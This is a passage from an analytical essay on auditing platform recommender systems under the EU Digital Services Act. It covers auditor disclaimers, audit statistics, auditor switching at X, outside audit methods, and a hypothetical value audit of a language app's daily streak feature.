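KPMG also gave no conclusion on how TikTok assessed risks, reduced them or protected minors, because the Commission was already investigating these matters. Like EY and Deloitte, it added a general disclaimer about algorithms.

EY's version of that disclaimer, in Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), closely resembles the critics' complaint about designers. EY warns that algorithms may introduce "biases of the human programmer" and says it can offer no opinion on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel calls this a white flag, since the possibility of such biases is a reason to investigate. In EY's defence, no accepted standard exists for certifying that a ranking system is free of its makers' biases, and a firm that certified one anyway would mislead people more than a firm that declined. But EY did compare YouTube's recommendations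 before and after a user changed the settings, so it could at least have reported how much the recommendations changed.

The platforms also supply many of the standards that auditors apply. Google's management is responsible for interpreting the law and setting the benchmarks for YouTube, and EY agreed with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation. One rule forbids platforms from showing minors advertising based on profiling if they know "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. Meta defined reasonable certainty as the age the user had stated. Under that definition, Meta can show such advertising to a 13-year-old who says she is 19 without breaking the rule.

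Solarova and colleagues compared the reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They found that KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted it couldn't verify something, while EY gave YouTube positive ones for claims it didn't support with any figures. A platform that wants a good report therefore has a reason to prefer a less candid auditor.

Results improved in the second round of audits, published in late 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services. The figures below are the percentages of services that received each opinion. Article 25 of the Act forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users.

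| Requirement | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain main parameters (Article 27.1) | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Offer a feed without profiling (38.1) | 77 | 18 | 0 | 5 |
| Avoid manipulative design (25.1) | 50 | 30 | 5 | 15 |
| Assess risks (34.1) | 32 | 45 | 5 | 18 |
| Reduce risks (35.1) | 30 | 43 | 9 | 17 |

A year earlier, between 13 and 25 per cent of the opinions on each recommender requirement had been negative. KPMG sells audits, so it has an interest in showing that they work, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports. KPMG also acknowledges that many platforms still say too little about how they weight their parameters.

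Auditors gave companies the best marks for explanations and settings, which auditors can inspect directly, and were much less satisfied with how companies assess and reduce harm. Even a good mark for assessing and reducing harm may only reflect better paperwork. KPMG found that platforms' risk assessments had matured, but *From First to Second Iteration*, a review by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive progress in how the assessments dealt with elections and civic debate.

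Snapchat was one of only two services without a negative opinion, although staff at its parent company had written years earlier that streaks made it impossible to unplug for even a day. The auditor didn't necessarily make a mistake, because the Act doesn't mention streaks and a firm can approve the way a company reviews its designs without judging the designs themselves. But another service, which KPMG doesn't name, got a negative opinion for its infinite scroll and time-limited offers, so auditors can choose to judge specific features.

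### An auditor the platform can replace

Platforms choose and pay their auditors, as companies usually do for financial audits. Albert (2025) says in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that what happened at X shows the weakness of this arrangement.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, cut back its planned tests of the recommender system because the necessary experts weren't available. Yet FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on how a platform assessed and reduced its risks, even though the Commission was investigating X. It found gaps in X's assessment of its recommender system. X's policy was to leave borderline posts up but limit their reach, and FTI criticised X for treating this purely as a safeguard when leaving the posts up could also create risks.

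X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on risk, arguing that the investigation was still open and the Act's meaning was uncertain. For the second audit, X hired BDO, which belongs to the same industry group as EY, KPMG and Deloitte. The group advises members that they should often withhold conclusions on matters the Commission is investigating, and BDO did so.

Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU rules require it to stop auditors from growing too close to their clients. Albert still finds X's switch from FTI to BDO conspicuous, because X could expect BDO to stay silent on points where FTI had been critical. If auditors give no opinion whenever the Commission investigates, the public will learn less about the platforms that most concern regulators.

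Under the Act, platforms already pay the Commission a yearly fee for supervising them. The fee can't exceed 0.05 per cent of a platform's worldwide net income, or €5 million for a company that earns €10 billion. If the Commission chose the auditors and paid them out of a similar fee, platforms would still bear the cost but couldn't replace a critical auditor with a less critical one.

### What outsiders can detect

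Researchers can also study a recommender system without the company's permission. Each method answers a different kind of question.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Whether a change in age, location or behaviour changes the feed | How many real people the change affects |
| Donated data | What real users saw and whether they wanted it | What people who didn't volunteer saw |
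| Statistical inference from public data | Which kinds of post or video get more views | Whether the ranking or the audience is responsible |

Test accounts, also called sock puppets, are software-controlled fake users that can reveal when a platform gives false explanations for its recommendations. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations would have missed this.

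Solarova's team also outline a test of whether a platform profiles minors for advertising. Researchers would create accounts for users aged 14 to 17 and others for users aged 18 to 25, give both groups the same interests, and run the accounts for up to an hour a day for 20 days. They would count the advertisements that matched those interests. The team would conclude that the platform profiles minors unless the younger group's accounts received significantly fewer matching advertisements.

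This rule treats a lack of evidence for a difference between adults and minors as proof that the platform is at fault. Suppose 30 of the adults' 100 advertisements match their interests, compared with 20 of the minors' 100. The difference of 10 percentage points has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it isn't statistically significant and the platform fails. With 1,000 advertisements per group and the same percentages, the margin falls to about 4 points and the platform passes. A better test would compare the minors' accounts with accounts of the same age that had shown no interests, because some advertisements for football boots reach accounts regardless of their interests.

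Test accounts also behave more simply than people do. A bot that watches every fitness video to the end may receive a feed that hardly any human would get. Auditors can avoid this problem by using data donated by real users, for example through a browser extension that records what they see. Milli and colleagues did this on X, so they could compare the feed with what people said they wanted. But volunteers may differ from other users, and their feeds also reflect years of their own choices, so donated data alone often can't separate the software's influence from the user's.

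Audits can cover large numbers of posts by using public data such as view counts. In *Auditing Engagement Incentives in the Kidfluencer Ecosystem*, Wei, Yang and Chen (2026) studied YouTube channels that feature children. They used AI models and keyword rules to rate videos for signs of exploitation, such as scripted performances or emotional bait, meaning titles and thumbnails that exaggerate a child's distress. Across 47 channels centred on children, videos with this emotional bait typically had 65.6 per cent more views than other videos on the same channel. Product placement made no clear difference to views.

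The researchers' ratings are rough, as human annotators who checked a sample agreed with the software on only about two-thirds of the videos it had flagged as exploitative overall. The researchers also couldn't see how YouTube scores videos, so they couldn't tell whether its ranking favours crying children or viewers click on them wherever they appear. A parent deciding what to film next has the same incentive in either case, but only a ranking that favours crying children would be a choice by YouTube's designers.

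Audits conducted from outside a company are least able to show why its designers made the choices they did. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, found a political skew in the feeds of two platforms and wrote that its data couldn't pinpoint the reasons. More test accounts or donated feeds would not have solved this, because a founder's convictions and a revenue target can produce identical recommendations.

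Outsiders can also run experiments on real people, as several teams have done on X, but only with changes they can make themselves. Nobody outside Duolingo, for example, can remove the streak for 10,000 learners. Article 40 may help, because rules in force since October 2025 set out how researchers approved by regulators can apply for data that isn't public. The results of companies' own holdout experiments would be especially worth requesting. Companies may not cooperate readily, though. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports a preliminary finding that both companies may have made it burdensome for researchers to get even public data, and that the data they got was often partial or unreliable.

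### Six steps for a value audit

interface, a European think tank, advises auditors of recommender systems to pick specific scenarios, measure each in several ways and write up the results so that others can reproduce them. A value audit needs the same discipline, but it also has to find out how much people think each result should matter. One way to do this is as follows.

1. List the choices in the design, including what it counts, what it ignores and what happens by default.
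2. For each choice, name the good it favours and what it costs.
3. Measure the effects against a holdout group, including effects the company doesn't normally track.
4. Compare these effects with what users say they want, separately for groups who live differently.
5. Let panels from different groups, and the makers themselves, set the weight of each effect.
6. Find out how much of the makers' decision came from their own values, and how much from the data they had or a revenue target they had to meet.

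The audit can also cover people other than users. Stray and colleagues hold that the values of everyone a design affects should matter, including people who don't use it. For a language app, this may add few people beyond a partner whose dinner is delayed while the user keeps a streak going. For a feed, it could add musicians or the targets of a rumour.

### A worked example: the daily streak

A company with a language app could randomly give 10,000 new users a streak, which counts consecutive days of practice, and leave another 10,000 without one. After 30 days, all of them would take a test and fill in a survey, including those who had stopped using the app.

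The streak involves several design choices. Designers decided to count days, end each day at midnight, require only one lesson a day and reset the count to zero after a missed day. They also decided that a conversation with a Spanish neighbour doesn't count towards the streak. Each choice had an alternative; Khan Academy, for instance, counts weeks.

The daily unit favours regular practice, which somewhat discourages rest and disadvantages people with irregular hours. The one-lesson rule favours showing up over studying for longer. An auditor should record these preferences before seeing any results. Otherwise, the auditor may be tempted to decide that a feature encouraged perseverance if people used it a lot, or that it pressured them if they complained.

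#### Measuring the effects

| | With streak | Without streak | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still active at day 30 | 42% | 36% | 6 points (4.7 to 7.3) |
| Regret their use | 18% | 11% | 7 points (6.0 to 8.0) |
| Average gain in test score | Same | Same | 0 (−0.03 to 0.03 standard deviations) |

The last interval assumes that scores vary about equally in both groups. Because the company assigned people at random, the auditor can be confident that the streak caused the first two differences. For every 10,000 people who got the streak, about 600 more were still active and 700 more regretted their use.

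It matters that everyone answered the survey. If only active users had answered, the same percentages would mean that 756 of 4,200 people regretted their use with the streak and 396 of 3,600 without it. The extra 360 could all be people who would otherwise have left. In that case the streak would have kept them practising when they wished they had stopped, but it would not have caused any regret among people who would have stayed anyway. The company would need different remedies for these two problems, such as an easier way to quit for the first and a gentler streak for the second.

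The equal test scores rule out all but a very small average benefit over the month, so this experiment gives the company no basis for advertising that streaks help people learn. Streaks might still help over a year if the extra learners keep practising for long enough, but only a longer holdout could show that. It could also be that beginners learned more and people who switched to the easiest lessons to save their streaks learned less, leaving the average unchanged.

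This doesn't make the streak a bad feature. More than four in five people who had it did not regret using the app, and someone who did might still want help to practise. The survey should ask about the streak directly, for example whether people would turn it off if they could. If most would keep it, the company could offer a switch to turn it off. The survey should also ask how people want to practise, because a learner who wants two long sessions a week has a different complaint from one who wants no reminders.

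#### Night-shift workers

In the app's records, night-shift workers also lose their streaks three times as often as other users. One likely reason is that midnight falls during their shift. If a nurse does one lesson at 11 p.m. on Monday and the next at 1 a.m. on Wednesday, she loses her streak for missing Tuesday, even though only 26 hours have passed.

This comparison is weaker than the others because nobody assigned people to night shifts at random. Night workers may also be more tired or have less time to study. The auditor can partly separate these explanations by recalculating the streaks under another rule, such as one lesson every 36 hours. If most of the gap disappears, the midnight deadline was the main cause.

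The fact that night workers lose more streaks doesn't prove that the feature harms them overall. To find out, the auditor would have to compare night workers who had the feature with those who didn't. With 500 people in each group, the difference in the share who stayed active would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, as large as the feature's effect on the average user. The company would have to recruit more night workers to get a useful answer.

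#### Setting the weights

The auditor now knows that the streak keeps six more people in every hundred practising and leaves seven more with regrets. Someone has to decide how many additional people with regrets are acceptable for each extra person who keeps practising.

The auditor puts this question to a panel of day workers and a panel of night-shift workers, both chosen by lot, and to the team that designed the streak. They answer before they see the results, so that nobody can pick a number to get the verdict they want. If a group would accept *r* extra people with regrets for each extra active user, its verdict on the streak is:

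$$\text{net value per 100 users} = 6r - 7$$

The streak passes if *r* is above 7/6, or about 1.17. Suppose these are the typical answers:

| Group | Regretful users accepted per extra active user | Net value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design team | 2 | 5 | Keep |
| Day workers | 1 | −1 | Drop, narrowly |
| Night-shift workers | 0.5 | −4 | Drop |

A repeat of the experiment might reverse the day workers' verdict and favour the streak. Chance could have moved their result by about 1.7 points in either direction, assuming the errors in the two measurements are independent. The other two verdicts would probably stay the same.

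Only this step bears directly on whose values the streak serves. The 6 and the 7 would have been the same if nurses had designed the feature, and most people might have chosen even a very harmful streak. If all three groups had answered 2, the app would still leave hundreds of people with regrets, but critics couldn't blame its makers' unusual values. In the table, the makers differ from both groups of users by enough to change the decision, which is the evidence critics need to support their claim but seldom have.

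The panels' answers may depend on how the question is put, just as users' slider settings changed when researchers offered them longer or shorter lists of values. To check, the auditor could word the question differently for half of each panel, for instance by asking how many extra active users would make up for one person's regret, and see whether the two halves agree. Somebody also has to decide how to combine the panels' answers. If each group counted in proportion to its size, night workers would almost never change the outcome.

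The company may not need to settle this if it changes the design. A streak that allows two days off a week, or lets each person choose when her day ends, might keep most of the extra learners and cause less regret. The company could test either change the same way, and all three groups might approve of it.

#### Values, data or targets

The design team's answer of 2 doesn't by itself explain why the company built the streak. Suppose an executive had told the team that at least 40 per cent of new users must still be active after 30 days. The app reaches 42 per cent with the streak and 36 per cent without it. A team that privately agreed with the night workers would have had to keep the streak too, unless it found another way to reach the target. The auditor should look for written targets and ask whoever set them the question the panels answered. That answer may not explain the target either,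 because an executive might give the same answer as the day workers but have set the target because of a promise to investors.

Incomplete data can mislead a team with ordinary values. If the company tracked only who came back, its designers would have seen a gain of 6 points and no sign of regret. Keeping the streak would then not show that they were willing to accept users' regret, because they hadn't measured it. Dated test reports and emails can show what they knew.

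It is harder to tell whether people's work has shaped their values. Designers who spend years trying to get users to return may come to believe that returning is what matters. The auditor could compare them with new recruits, or with designers at a nonprofit that teaches languages. If recruits answer like the day workers and experienced staff answer 2, the difference more likely comes from the job than from applicants' backgrounds. However, recruits who disagree with the company may also leave sooner.

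Such an audit would need the company's cooperation, which current EU law wouldn't compel. None of the 23 services in KPMG's comparison is a language app. Platforms that the Act does cover could include the panels in their existing risk assessments, because they must already publish information about any consultations they held while preparing those assessments. But that duty applies only "where applicable", and the Act doesn't say that the people consulted should set the weights.
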